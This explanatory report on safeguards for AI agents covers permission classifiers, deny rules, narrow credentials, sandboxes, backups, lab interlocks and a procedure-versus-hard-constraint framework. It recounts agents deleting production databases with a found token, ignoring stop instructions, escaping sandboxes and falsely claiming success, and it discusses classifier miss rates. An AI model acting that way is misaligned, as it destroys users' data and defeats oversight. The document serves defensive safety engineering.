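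Nobody has published a measurement of this overlap, but some test results hint at it. The classifier missed 11% of commands that the vendor had planted and 17% of those that an agent had chosen itself. Ji and colleagues, whose agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the highest miss rates of all. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had described the same model as powering the classifier. These tests differed in too many other ways to isolate the cause. A direct test would give the same agent's mistakes to reviewers built on different companies' models.

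Some protections in auto mode are still written instructions. If a user tells the agent not to publish anything yet, the classifier treats this as a reason to block publishing, even where its usual rules would allow it. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time to find the instruction, and Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when the harness compacts a long session. Summer Yue suspected that her instruction had been lost this way when her agent began deleting email. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic advises users to write a deny rule, which the harness enforces in every mode, including bypass mode.

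A deny rule doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgement of what the user meant, so reviewer fatigue and misread permission don't affect it. But it blocks only the actions it matches, so an agent with access to a general command line may still find another way to delete the files the rule was meant to protect.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its own testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the advice covers a few important decisions, when people are more likely to pay attention. Willison would rather depend less on any reviewer. He wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that a wrong approval can do less damage.

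## The PocketOS deletion: credentials, sandboxes and backups as limits

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. A single request to the company's cloud provider removed the data and the backups in about nine seconds. The agent's written rules against destructive actions did not stop it. Several limits outside the model could have prevented the loss, but PocketOS and its provider had none of them in place for that request.

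### What happened at PocketOS

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He had been using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where the company tries out changes before they go live. It found that a credential did not match.
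2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the cloud storage that holds a database's files.
3. It searched for a way to do this and found an API token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent a delete request with that token to Railway, the cloud provider. Railway carried out the request at once. The volume held the production database.

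Some later reports describe the deletion incorrectly. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and then looked for the backups. Crane and Railway agree that the agent used a Railway token and made a single request, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also names Railway and a single call. Deleting the volume also removed the backups, so the agent did not have to look for them.

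When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. As with Replit's agent, its explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. But Crane says the rules it admitted breaking match Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own, and calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

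According to Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. The account does not specify which copy the company used.

### Four limits that could have saved the data

| Limit | Situation on 24 April | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
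| A token that can only manage domains | The token covered everything in the account | Railway would have refused the request |
| A delay before deletion | 48 hours in Railway's dashboard, none for requests from programs | Crane could have cancelled the deletion |
| Approval by a second party | None | Railway would have waited for a person's answer |
| A recent backup that the token could not reach | None that Crane could use himself | He could have restored the data without waiting for Railway |

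Crane and Railway disagree about the first limit, credentials. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower ones, including tokens tied to one project or even one environment. He concedes that the screen for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create one gave it too much access.

These accounts can be reconciled. Project tokens are limited in where they work, but Abdelwahab mentions no way to limit what they can do there. If Crane needed a token to manage the live service's domains, even one restricted to the live environment might have been able to delete the live database.

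Railway already had a 48-hour delay on deletions, but only for people who clicked a button in the dashboard. It had a warning 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, when another customer used the same kind of request to try to remove one of two conflicting volumes and chose the wrong one. In the exchange, which antjanlaban (2026) posted as *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee confirmed that such requests bypassed the delay. The customer appears to have made this mistake without an agent, so a delay would have protected people as well. Railway extended the delay to all deletions after the PocketOS loss.

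For the third limit, Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, among other options, but an agent could do that too. A message to someone's phone would work, provided the agent cannot read it. Requests to delete a production database suit a human reviewer because they are rare and easy to describe in plain words.

### DataTalks.Club: the wrong list of things to destroy

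Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev had lost the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. He was using Claude Code as his agent and AWS as his provider. Fortune (2026) reported the loss in March and traced it to a set-up mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, dates the deletion to the night of 26 February and explains how the mistake led to it.

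Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it has built. The file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform began building everything again. He stopped it partway and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates.

While the agent worked, he copied the old state file across in an archive. The agent unpacked the archive and, without him noticing, replaced the new state file with the old one. It then proposed that Terraform destroy everything listed in the file. He let it because he thought the file listed only duplicates, but it now included the production system.

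The automatic backups disappeared with the database, which held two and a half years of students' work. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had told the agent not to touch production. He was running it in a mode that skips permission prompts, but a prompt might not have prevented the deletion, because he saw the destroy command and did not object. He understood the command but was wrong about what it would act on. AWS's deletion protection, which he turned on afterwards, would have blocked the deletion despite his mistake.

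### Testing the limits

The three requirements for a reference monitor are a good test for limits like these. The check must always be invoked, it must be tamperproof, and it must be small enough to verify.

Railway's delay failed the first requirement because programs could delete a volume without it. A check can also come at the wrong moment. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and several known software flaws. One flaw, since fixed, let Claude Code run a project's code before the user had said whether to trust the project. Rashidi also describes agents that check a file or web page and then act after it has changed, much as Grigorev approved a command while picturing an older list. In one set of tests, a combination of defences reduced such faults only from 12% of runs to 8%.

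Deletion protection does worse on the second requirement. Grigorev notes that anyone with the right access can switch it off from the command line and then delete the database. Deletion protection prevents accidents, but it is not a hard constraint if the agent's own credential can turn it off.

The third requirement is hard to meet with a long list of forbidden commands, because the list has to anticipate every way of causing the damage it is meant to prevent. A rule that delays every deletion by 48 hours takes one sentence to state, and a tester can try each way of deleting data. One project that Rashidi covers tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

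### Least-privilege credentials

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The service checks the agent's credential with every request and refuses anything outside the credential's scope. This check is well placed because it runs on the provider's computers, independently of the model. Replit's separation of development and production databases relies on the same principle.

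Limiting an agent's credentials mostly takes attention. Someone has to work out which permissions each task needs, and the task stops if they leave one out. Credentials also have to expire, or they remain usable long after the job they were for. The PocketOS token was long-lived and stored on a disk. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that issues tokens for a single part of a task and withdraws them when that part ends.

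A narrow credential still permits mistakes within its scope. For example, an agent with a token for managing domains could take every customer's website offline. A narrow credential also does little good if the agent can find a broader one. Railway offers a connection for AI tools with short-lived access and a fixed set of operations, but the PocketOS agent reached Railway directly with a token it had found. The safer connection would have restrained the agent only if that token had not been there, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent using the connection cannot "go rogue" is too strong.

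### Operating-system sandboxes

A sandbox limits what an agent can read, change or run, so it might have hidden the PocketOS token. That depends on where the token was, because a sandbox that gives the agent access to a whole project folder also exposes any passwords left there.

Sandboxing slows an agent down, though the slowdown can be modest. IsolateGPT, a system in Rashidi's survey, keeps an agent's third-party components apart and slowed most test queries by less than 30%. Set-up is probably the larger drawback. A programming agent may need to install software, start a test database or read a shared library, and the sandbox has to be configured to allow each of these.

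A sandbox doesn't protect against those openings or against faults in the sandbox itself. Agents sometimes get past restrictions. Grigorev describes this happening with a blocked command, and Rashidi reports it from a benchmark of deliberately weakened sandboxes. At a 2026 hacking contest in Berlin, entrants demonstrated real vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, under rules that excluded attacks relying on unsafe modes. A sandbox therefore needs security updates like any other software, and it makes sense to keep valuable credentials out of it even when it seems secure.

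### Network allowlists

A network allowlist restricts an agent to the addresses on the list. If PocketOS had left Railway off the list, the delete request would not have reached Railway. But the agent also could not have done any job that involved Railway, which may have included the one it was working on.

Most allowlists are too coarse to resolve this. Railway accepts many kinds of request at one address, and whether a request shows a volume or deletes it depends only on the request's text. A filter that checks the text can distinguish the two, but it has to be written for each service's format and updated when that format changes. ceLLMate, a system in Rashidi's survey, takes this approach for agents that use web browsers. It checks the browser's requests instead of clicks, because any lasting change to a website requires a request.

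An allowlist also needs maintenance, since every new supplier or software library requires an entry. It cannot control what an agent sends to a permitted address. If the list includes a site where anyone can publish files, the agent can publish confidential ones there.

### Rate and spending limits

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. It works well against harm that accumulates. Limited to five deletions a minute, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email could have removed only about 15 messages in the three minutes she spent telling it to stop. But under the same limit, clearing 10,000 old messages, which she might have wanted, would have taken 33 hours.

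A rate limit on destructive requests, which Crane complains Railway lacked, would not have helped him, because the agent needed only one request. A limit has to count whatever makes the action dangerous. For Grigorev, that was the number of resources Terraform changed. He expected it to create five or six, and it planned about a hundred. A cap of 20 changes per run would have stopped that first mistake, and very probably the destroy command too, since by then Terraform's list of resources covered the whole platform.

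A spending limit makes the provider refuse further paid work once the bill reaches a set amount. This limits the bill from an agent that keeps renting computers or repeating an expensive query. It can also halt a useful job just before it finishes, and it doesn't prevent deletions, which usually cost nothing.

### Protected backups

A backup limits the loss after an agent acts but does not restrain the agent, and it works only if whatever destroys the original cannot also destroy the copy. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both appeared to have two safeguards, the stored data and its backup, but in each case one command deleted both, a clear example of common-cause failure. Both companies recovered because their providers held copies that the customers could neither see nor delete.

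Grigorev now exports a copy every night to storage that Terraform does not manage. About an hour after the automatic backup, a program tests it by building a new database from it and running a simple query to confirm that the data is readable. The program then stops the database to save money. A backup that nobody has restored may look ready and still fail, as the switch at Buncefield did.

The new copies are still in the same AWS account as the original. A credential with full control of that account could delete the copies and the original, although AWS keeps earlier versions of the files and will not remove a storage area until someone has emptied it. Keeping the copies in a separate account with its own credentials would prevent a single credential from deleting everything, but it would mean running another account.

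### What developers say and what they do

Developers who build agents mostly favour such limits. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* reports a survey with 80 valid responses, in which 80.8% rated it effective to enforce high-risk constraints below the prompt layer, meaning in the software and permissions around the model instead of in its instructions.

The figure measures respondents' opinions, since the researchers did not compare accidents with and without these limits. Respondents gave slightly higher ratings to writing down recurring project knowledge for the agent and to having it ask a person when information is missing. The category also combines sandboxes and narrow credentials with explicit human authorisation, which depends on someone reading the request.

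Interviews with 20 developers from 12 organisations suggest that developers who approve of safeguards do not always use them. Some teams were reluctant to add safeguards that might reduce performance, even when they knew the risks. One developer said that for the sake of efficiency "we run with our eyes closed" and deal with problems when they occur. Fifteen of the 20 worked at large technology companies, so lack of money or expertise is unlikely to be the main reason.

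### Are the limits worth their cost?

Grigorev makes a reasonable case that such limits can take more work than they are worth. He would give a team separate AWS accounts for development and production, but he thinks separate accounts and a formal approval process for each change are excessive for one person. He has moved his new project into its own Terraform set-up and accepts the remaining risk.

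He also misjudged the cost of combining the two projects, which he did against Claude Code's advice to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. After the loss he began paying about 10% more for AWS support. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and now reviews each plan and runs it himself. This gives up much of the convenience he wanted from an agent, and it still relies on the person who let the destroy command through.

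A sandbox suited to the task can also reduce interruptions. One study in Rashidi's survey examined 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent systems and found that users often had to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to their files and having its work repeatedly stop for approval. An agent can work without asking for approval inside a sandbox that contains nothing valuable. But if the sandbox keeps blocking ordinary work, people will disable it, as factory workers do with inconvenient machine guards.

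It is harder to say which limit gives the most protection for the resources it requires. Rashidi surveyed five papers on isolation and six on access control and found that none compared the two approaches on a shared test. The surveyed enforcement systems also did not deal with mistakes by whoever writes the rules. A mistake of this kind left PocketOS with a token for managing domains that had unrestricted permissions.

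### Preventing an action and undoing it

Narrow credentials, sandboxes and allowlists prevent actions, while backups and delayed deletion make them reversible. Reversibility often interferes less with the agent's work, because nobody has to decide in advance which deletions are mistakes. It can also be fast. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, a system that saves and restores an agent's working environment in a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed.

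During Railway's 48-hour delay, a deleted volume stays on the customer's list. One customer, meirelon, took this to mean that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*). An agent could easily make the same mistake. Railway told another customer in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that nobody can shorten the wait. This is a nuisance for someone who wants the data gone, but it also means that an agent cannot skip the delay.

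An undo period helps only if someone notices the deletion before the period ends. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, because losing a production database is obvious. The loss of an archive that staff open twice a year could easily go unnoticed for more than 48 hours, by which time a 48-hour undo period would have ended.

PocketOS got its records back, but the rental firms had already spent a Saturday without them. A backup also will not help if an agent publishes customers' personal details or sends a payment to a fraudster. Limits on actions like these have to work before the agent acts.

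## Laboratory agents behind physical interlocks

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered their data because their cloud providers held copies. An agent that operates laboratory equipment could wreck a machine or injure someone, which a backup can't undo. But many laboratory machines already have interlocks to guard against human mistakes, and an agent can work behind the same ones. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that worked behind a coating machine's existing interlocks.

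### From a recipe to a coating

The machine works by sputtering, in which argon ions strike a piece of material called the target and knock off some of the material, which then crosses a vacuum and forms a film on another surface (George Mason University, 2025). The process can injure people as well as damage equipment. The University of Münster lists electric shock, burns and crushed fingers among the hazards of its sputtering system.

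Penkov and colleagues wanted an X-ray mirror made of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. The machine moves a piece of glass from one target to the other, and a shutter sets how long each layer grows. Whoever writes the recipe therefore needs to know how fast each material builds up.

A command from the agent takes this path:

1. The agent reads the machine's description of its devices and recipe language, then writes a recipe that includes the exposure time for each layer.
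2. A program called the bridge forwards the recipe to the application that controls the machine. The bridge makes no safety decisions.
3. The control application checks the agent's access key. This key lets the agent inspect the machine and check, upload, start or abort recipes, but not command a device directly.
4. A validator checks that the recipe is well formed.
5. The control application carries out the recipe and applies the interlocks where it communicates with the hardware.
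6. Separate motor controllers time the shutter, because the Windows computer cannot keep time accurately enough.

On the sputtering machine, commands from the operator's panels and from the agent pass through the same interlocks, so the machine refuses any action from the agent that it would refuse from a panel. By contrast, requests from programs bypassed Railway's 48-hour delay.

*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for an X-ray source in Berkeley, California. Motor controllers and independent radiation-safety systems reject unsafe commands "regardless of origin". The agent software also prompts the operator to confirm large motor movements, but Pandolfi and colleagues do not count this as a primary safety mechanism.

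### How physical are the interlocks?

The sputtering machine's interlocks do not depend on the agent, but they run in the machine's control software. As with the Therac-25, the concern is that a fault in that software could both disable an interlock and issue the dangerous command. The vacuum system has more protection because a separate industrial controller runs it and the computer can only read its state.

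The manual chapter *Interlocks and Setpoints* describes a stronger arrangement on another coating machine. Opening the chamber door electro-mechanically disables the sources that produce the coating, so they cannot run even if the software commands them to. The machine also has pressure limits that anyone logged in as a supervisor can change. An agent with that login could presumably loosen the pressure limits, but it could not run the sources with the door open.

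Checking the numbers in a command does not replace physical interlocks. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) describes software that rejects out-of-range values before they reach a microscope, but says the instrument still needs hardware interlocks, such as switches that stop the stage at the end of its travel.

### What the agent achieved

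The agent produced four mirrors that counted towards the result. Penkov and colleagues had decided beforehand that a mirror would pass if its average layer pair was within 3% of the target thickness. The first two were 20.5% and 19.6% too thick, mainly because carbon built up about 30% faster than the laboratory's records indicated. The agent used X-ray measurements of those mirrors to calculate new exposure times. The third mirror missed the target by 2.26% and the fourth, after another correction, by 0.79%.

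The agent could not alter the measurements, which makes the improvement credible, but four mirrors from one machine are a small sample. Penkov and colleagues also planned to make a mirror from a human-written recipe in the new software, but did not. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software. The paper nevertheless reports 16 defects in the equipment, software and records, including several in the company's products.

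Nobody deliberately tried to break the safety layer, and Penkov and colleagues do not claim that it would resist a determined attempt. All four mirror runs finished without an alarm, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the interlocks would handle a dangerous recipe. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) attacked their own safety filter and found that it enforced the limits operators had set, but that disguised code could evade one of its checks.

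The agent also ignored an instruction. The control software refused three uploads because the operator had left it in local mode, which blocks remote control. The agent's instructions were to stop in that situation, but it kept checking whether remote mode had come on until a second model session supervising the work shut it down. Local mode still kept the recipes off the machine. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025) had already reported that agents running a microscope could deviate from their instructions.

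On another occasion, a pressure fault paused five runs in a row, and each time the agent read the log and retried without consulting anyone, somewhat as the Therac-25 operators had pressed "proceed". Retrying was the right choice because the pressure controller did not respond to the first setting after each run but responded to the second. The recipe also required confirmation that both sources were working before any material reached the glass, which provided another check in case a retry was wrong.

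### Could the written rules become interlocks?

Penkov and colleagues left several rules as project policy, so the operator has to apply them. The table describes what it would take to turn each one into an interlock.

| Policy rule | What an interlock would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Use the right power-supply mode | A list of permitted modes and a reliable reading from the supply | The supply's readings were out of date during the first attempt |
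| Do not raise the power to a target too quickly | A maximum rate for each target, enforced by the control software or the power supply | Someone has to update the limits when the targets change |
| Keep the run within a time limit | A timer that the recipe cannot reset | Stopping partway could ruin the mirror, and a full shutdown takes about 30 seconds |
| Keep the film within thickness limits | A sensor that measures the film as it grows | Without one, software can only estimate thickness from time |
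| Get a person's authorization for a new target or pair of materials | A key or login that the agent does not have, and a way to identify the fitted target | The person may approve without checking |

The limits on power and time look easiest to convert, because the control software already handles those values. *An Automated Magnetron Sputtering Chamber for Ferroelectric Thin Film Deposition* (Udovenko, Mercer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, built at Pennsylvania State University, that checks a recipe's settings against preset safe bounds before the run starts. A statistical method proposed the recipes, but the check would work the same way if a language model proposed them.

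Such a limit can restrict research. Udovenko and colleagues capped the power to their scandium target for safety, and their results suggested that more power might have improved the film further. A researcher who wanted to test this would have good reason to ask for a higher limit, so the laboratory needs a procedure for deciding who may change it.

A thickness limit is harder to enforce. Control software that refused any carbon layer thicker than 6 nanometres would still have allowed the run for the first mirror, whose layers were really about 7 nanometres thick. It would have multiplied the exposure of 133 seconds by the recorded rate of 0.0403 nanometres per second and obtained 5.4 nanometres. The recorded rate was wrong, and both the recipe and the check would have relied on it. Only an independent measurement could avoid this common-cause failure.

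An interlock can enforce only part of human authorization. The control software could hold a recipe until someone releases it, much as the hospital software waits for a pharmacist, but it could not make that person read the recipe. A target change gives people an opportunity to check, since somebody has to fit the new target by hand.

Wang and colleagues' agent writes code for an experiment at Duke University that traps charged atoms. Before any code reaches the equipment, a filter runs it in a simulation and compares each operation with limits set for that device. The filter blocks values outside the limits and refers operations on any device without set limits to a person. A hard constraint keeps some equipment entirely out of the agent's reach. For example, the oven that supplies the atoms runs from a separate power supply, and the agent has no interface to it.

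Even this filter depends on a procedure. To save time, it stores approvals for code that has passed and lets identical code run again without another simulation. If an operator tightens a limit, the old approvals stay valid until the operator cancels them by hand. If the operator forgot, the new limit would appear to be in force but previously approved code could still exceed it, a gap much like the missing padlock at Buncefield.

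### Recommendations for shared facilities

A sputtering machine usually has one operator at a time, but at a large X-ray source, scientists, scheduled scripts and several agents may all try to move the same equipment. In September 2026, Du and colleagues published recommendations based on their work with agents at Argonne's X-ray source.

They regard an agent as a fallible operator, not a safety controller, so they want a limit on a motor's travel, for example, enforced in the motor's firmware or in the control system. If that is impossible, fixed code in the agent's tools should enforce it. A request outside the limits should fail before it reaches the hardware, and a human operator should be able to override the agent immediately.

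The control system gives every motor position, temperature and shutter its own named channel. Du and colleagues recommend a gateway that is read-only by default and exposes only the channels a task needs. It can also record the agent's requests and limit their rate. Similarly, 12 of the sputtering agent's 16 tools could only inspect the machine.

The last recommendation is a shared lock on every path that can change the machine. Without one, an agent could move a sample while a scientist's script was measuring it, even though each command was safe on its own. Only the program or person holding the lock could move the equipment, and everyone else would wait or be refused. The lock has to expire safely if its holder crashes, and an operator must be able to revoke it. Du and colleagues want it as close to the hardware as possible, because a lock inside one agent's harness cannot stop a second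 program from connecting to the machine separately.

Du and colleagues' own facility does not yet meet this standard everywhere. The particle accelerator that feeds its X-ray instruments has a single control system with a few million channels, and nothing decides which agent gets access when two try to use the same part of it. They say this has caused no practical problem so far, because most agents there can only read data and the rest can write only to listed channels within set limits.

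Approval prompts need similar care. One of the facility's tool servers moves equipment as soon as it receives a command, because its designers expect the harness to ask a person for approval first. If someone connects a harness that does not ask, the equipment moves without review. At Buncefield, too, one company relied on another to supply an essential part. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes an agent platform, now in use on the accelerator, that lets users turn approval of the agent's plans on or off with a short typed command. This is convenient for routine work, but it makes the review only as dependable as the person who chooses the setting.

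### A safe run can make a useless mirror

Interlocks can keep equipment within its limits, but they can't check whether it produces the intended film. The recipe for the first two mirrors passed validation without warnings, yet both mirrors failed. The ruthenium layer beneath each of the four mirrors was also too thin, at about 13 nanometres instead of 19.7.

In one run, the operator forgot to load the glass, and the machine carried out every step on an empty holder. Neither the interlocks nor the agent could detect the error, though a sensor could prevent that particular mistake. The team discovered the empty holder later that day, when they went to measure the film's thickness.

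Incorrect labels can also defeat a check. While preparing instructions for the agent, Penkov found that the machine's configuration file had swapped the names of the argon and nitrogen valves. A recipe that specified argon could satisfy every rule and still open the nitrogen valve. The emulator used to practise recipes read the same file, so it could not reveal the error. Pandolfi and colleagues describe a session in which an agent building a control panel linked one name to the wrong device without flagging any doubt, and a scientist corrected it. A limit on a motor's travel would not catch that mistake, because the wrong motor can move without exceeding its limits.

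Wang and colleagues accept the same restriction in their filter, which checks whether the code could push a device past its limits but not whether the experiment makes sense. They expect the results to reveal errors in the physics. Relying on the results in this way works when someone measures them promptly and independently of the agent.

Penkov's team had X-ray results the next day and lost only a few hours of machine time on each bad mirror. Finding a fault late can do much more damage in a factory. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, warns that in chip-making, contamination or low yields can carry through several later processing steps before anyone detects them.

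## Which agent safeguards are procedures and which are hard constraints

An access key, a set of interlocks and some written rules constrained the agent on the sputtering machine. When the agent ignored the rule about stopping in local mode, the machine still did not run its recipes. Anyone who deploys an agent needs to know which safeguards would still work if the agent ignored its written rules.

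### Five questions

The accidents and experiments suggest five questions to ask about any safeguard. "Yes" is always the safer answer.

1. Does it hold if the agent ignores it? Replit's code freeze did not.
2. Does it stay on when the agent or a hurried user would rather have it off? A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode.
3. Does it work without a fresh judgement each time, by a person or a model? Piper Alpha's permits needed several people to get things right on the same evening.
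4. Does it cover every route to the harm? Railway's 48-hour delay covered its dashboard but not requests from programs.
5. Does it fail safe, so that the dangerous action stops when the safeguard breaks? Petrol kept flowing into Tank 912 with its switch disabled.

A safeguard is a hard constraint only if it works even when the agent ignores it, the agent cannot change it, and it covers every route to the action it is meant to prevent. A safeguard that needs a new judgement each time is at least partly a procedure. A hurried user or an unnoticed fault can still remove a hard constraint, so it is likely to last longer if it is hard to disable and its faults are easy to detect.

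| Safeguard | Holds if ignored | Stays on | Needs no fresh judgement | Covers every route | Fails safe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | No | Until someone changes the model | No | Yes, but unreliably | No | Procedure |
| Written instructions | No | No | No | As far as the wording goes | No | Procedure |
| Human approval | Yes | No | No | Only actions that trigger a prompt | Yes | Human reviewer behind an interlock |
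| Classifier | Yes | No | No | Only actions sent to it | Yes, in Claude Code | Automated reviewer behind an interlock |
| Permission rules | Yes | If the agent cannot edit them | Yes | Rarely | Only if the default is to refuse | Hard for the listed action, often soft for the harm |
| Sandbox | Yes | If the agent cannot change its settings | Yes | Yes, apart from its openings | Depends on the design | Hard constraint on what lies outside |
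| Narrow credential | Yes | If the agent cannot find a broader one | Yes | Yes, for that service | Usually, since an expired key opens nothing | Hard constraint |
| Protected backup | Yes | If a separate credential guards it | Yes | Only loss of data | No | Limits the loss, does not constrain |
| Hardware interlock | Yes | Mostly | Yes, between tests | Only the hazard it senses | Depends on the design | Hard constraint while maintained |

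### The doubtful placings

Model training is grouped with written instructions as a procedure because it only changes how likely the agent is to do something. This makes it closer to a conscientious worker's habits than to a locked lid. Some readers will object to the grouping because training, unlike any hard constraint in the table, still applies when the agent takes a route that nobody thought to block.

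Permission rules are harder to classify because a rule covers a particular action, and other actions may do the same harm. A rule that allows a few listed actions and blocks everything else is much stronger, as long as none of the listed actions can be used to do almost anything.

Whether a safeguard is a procedure or a hard constraint also depends on whom it has to stop, just as a trapped-key door may not stop someone who has the spare key. A deny rule in a settings file can be a hard constraint for the agent but only a reminder for the user, who can delete the line.

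"Fails safe" is the least settled column, because stopping is not always safe. Researchers at the University of York discuss the minimum-risk state, which a system should fall back to when something goes wrong. A driverless car may need only tens of seconds to slow down and pull over, but a ship might have to carry on for several days to reach port, or stay where it is until help arrives. Some agent tasks are more like the ship. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new system, and a cap on changes stops it halfway. The cap has worked as intended, but the records are now split between the two systems. Whoever sets the cap also has to plan how to resume or reverse the job.

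### The York hierarchy

John McDermid and colleagues at York have adapted the industrial hierarchy of controls to AI. They rank engineered controls outside the model above both human control and controls inside the model, and they call the order of the last two debatable.

The table supports the preference for outside controls. Engineers can test a small program that limits a motor's travel far more thoroughly than they can test a model, whose behaviour comes from training and is hard to predict from its inner workings.

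Human control and training are harder to rank with the evidence so far. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that human control is the weakest safeguard. But agents with little beyond their training to restrain them exceeded their authority in about a fifth of AuthorizationBench runs. These figures do not rank the two controls, because the first measures how often people catch dangerous commands and the second measures how often agents exceed their authority.

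Whether user approval or the model's training is the stronger safeguard probably depends on the decision. People judge requests better when they are rare and plainly worded, but by the hundredth routine command, the model's training is probably more reliable than the user's attention. A developer rarely has to choose between them, since every agent has some training and a person can be asked about the few actions that warrant it.

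A classifier doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the harness's ability to block a command is an engineered control, but a model's output determines which commands it blocks. It seems safer to evaluate the blocking mechanism and the model's classifications separately.

### The "runtime contract"

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (August 2026) supports a similar preference for different reasons. Its central claim is that the harness should enforce safety while the agent runs, because training cannot guarantee it. It sorts the mechanisms mainly by when they act.

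| Category | Examples | Result under the five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Permission gates, lists of allowed tools, classifiers for planted instructions | Mixed, since fixed rules and fallible reviewers share the category |
| Detective | Activity logs, anomaly detection | No constraint unless something responds in time |
| Corrective | Referral to a person, automatic rollback, ending the session | Limits the loss if it comes soon enough |
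| Structural | Sandboxes, caps on resources, network isolation, narrow default access | Hard constraints within their scope |

The structural category roughly matches hard constraints, because its mechanisms hold regardless of the model's behaviour. The preventive category is less useful for separating procedures from hard constraints, because it includes both a fixed list of tools and a classifier that may let through one in nine dangerous commands.

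The paper's example of an agent fixing a bug shows why the difference matters. The agent may read, write and search files and run the project's tests without approval, but it needs a person's approval to delete files, publish code or fetch anything from the network. However, tests are programs, and the agent can write them, so it could delete a file from inside a test without calling the delete command. The agent also runs in a sandbox with no network access and no files beyond the project folder, and the sandbox would contain the damage.

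The other half of the contract concerns proof. The harness should accept a task as finished only when it finds hard evidence, meaning something a program can check without trusting the model. For a bug fix, that could be the result of rerunning the developer's tests. For a legal brief, it could be a search confirming that each cited case exists. The researchers examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems and test harnesses and found such a gate in only two, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and a benchmark called OSWorld. Most of the others recorded the evidence but left users to check it.

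Evidence gates would catch an agent that claims to have finished a job it has not done, but, as the paper acknowledges, they come too late to prevent a deletion. For five of the 32 false claims of success it examines, the evidence the paper would require is a person's approval. A harness can verify that someone approved, but not that they checked the work. The hospital nurses who confirmed high-risk drugs without looking at them left the same record as those who looked.

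The paper's main evidence for the preventive half is a survey of 52 publicly reported incidents between March 2016 and January 2026. The researchers judged that a working harness could have fully prevented 40 of them and reduced the harm in 11. They attributed only one, involving Meta's game-playing system CICERO, mainly to the model's own goals. The survey gives good reason to look beyond the model, but these are judgements about what would have happened, made by people arguing for harnesses. Their imagined harness also includes filters and monitors that can miss things, so a hard constraint would not necessarily have stopped all 40 incidents.

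Researchers' priorities follow the opposite order to both York's ranking and this one. The same team estimates from the titles of 28,560 papers at three leading machine-learning conferences that 58–64% of the alignment papers dealt with training and only 5–8% with safeguards during use. The estimate excludes work published elsewhere, including much computer security research.

### Withheld tools and limited ability

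A developer can also protect something by never giving the agent the relevant tool, or can rely on the agent not being clever enough to do the damage. Neither quite counts as elimination, the top of the industrial hierarchy of controls, though both resemble it.

An agent without an email tool may still be able to send email by writing a program. More capable models are more likely to find such a route, so withholding the tool becomes a weaker safeguard as models improve. Withholding access is a stronger safeguard. If a mail server requires a password, even a more capable model can't send email through it without finding a password or a flaw in the server.

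Limited ability is an even weaker safeguard. An agent that cannot work out how to escape its sandbox is safe in that respect today, but nobody installed this limit or can inspect it. It can disappear when the developer moves to a new model, even if no settings change.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) describes this danger in a company that uses its own coding agent. A model upgrade changes the agent's behaviour overnight, but the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. The paper would require the company to detect any mismatch between the agent's abilities and its safeguards, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the agent to what they can cover.

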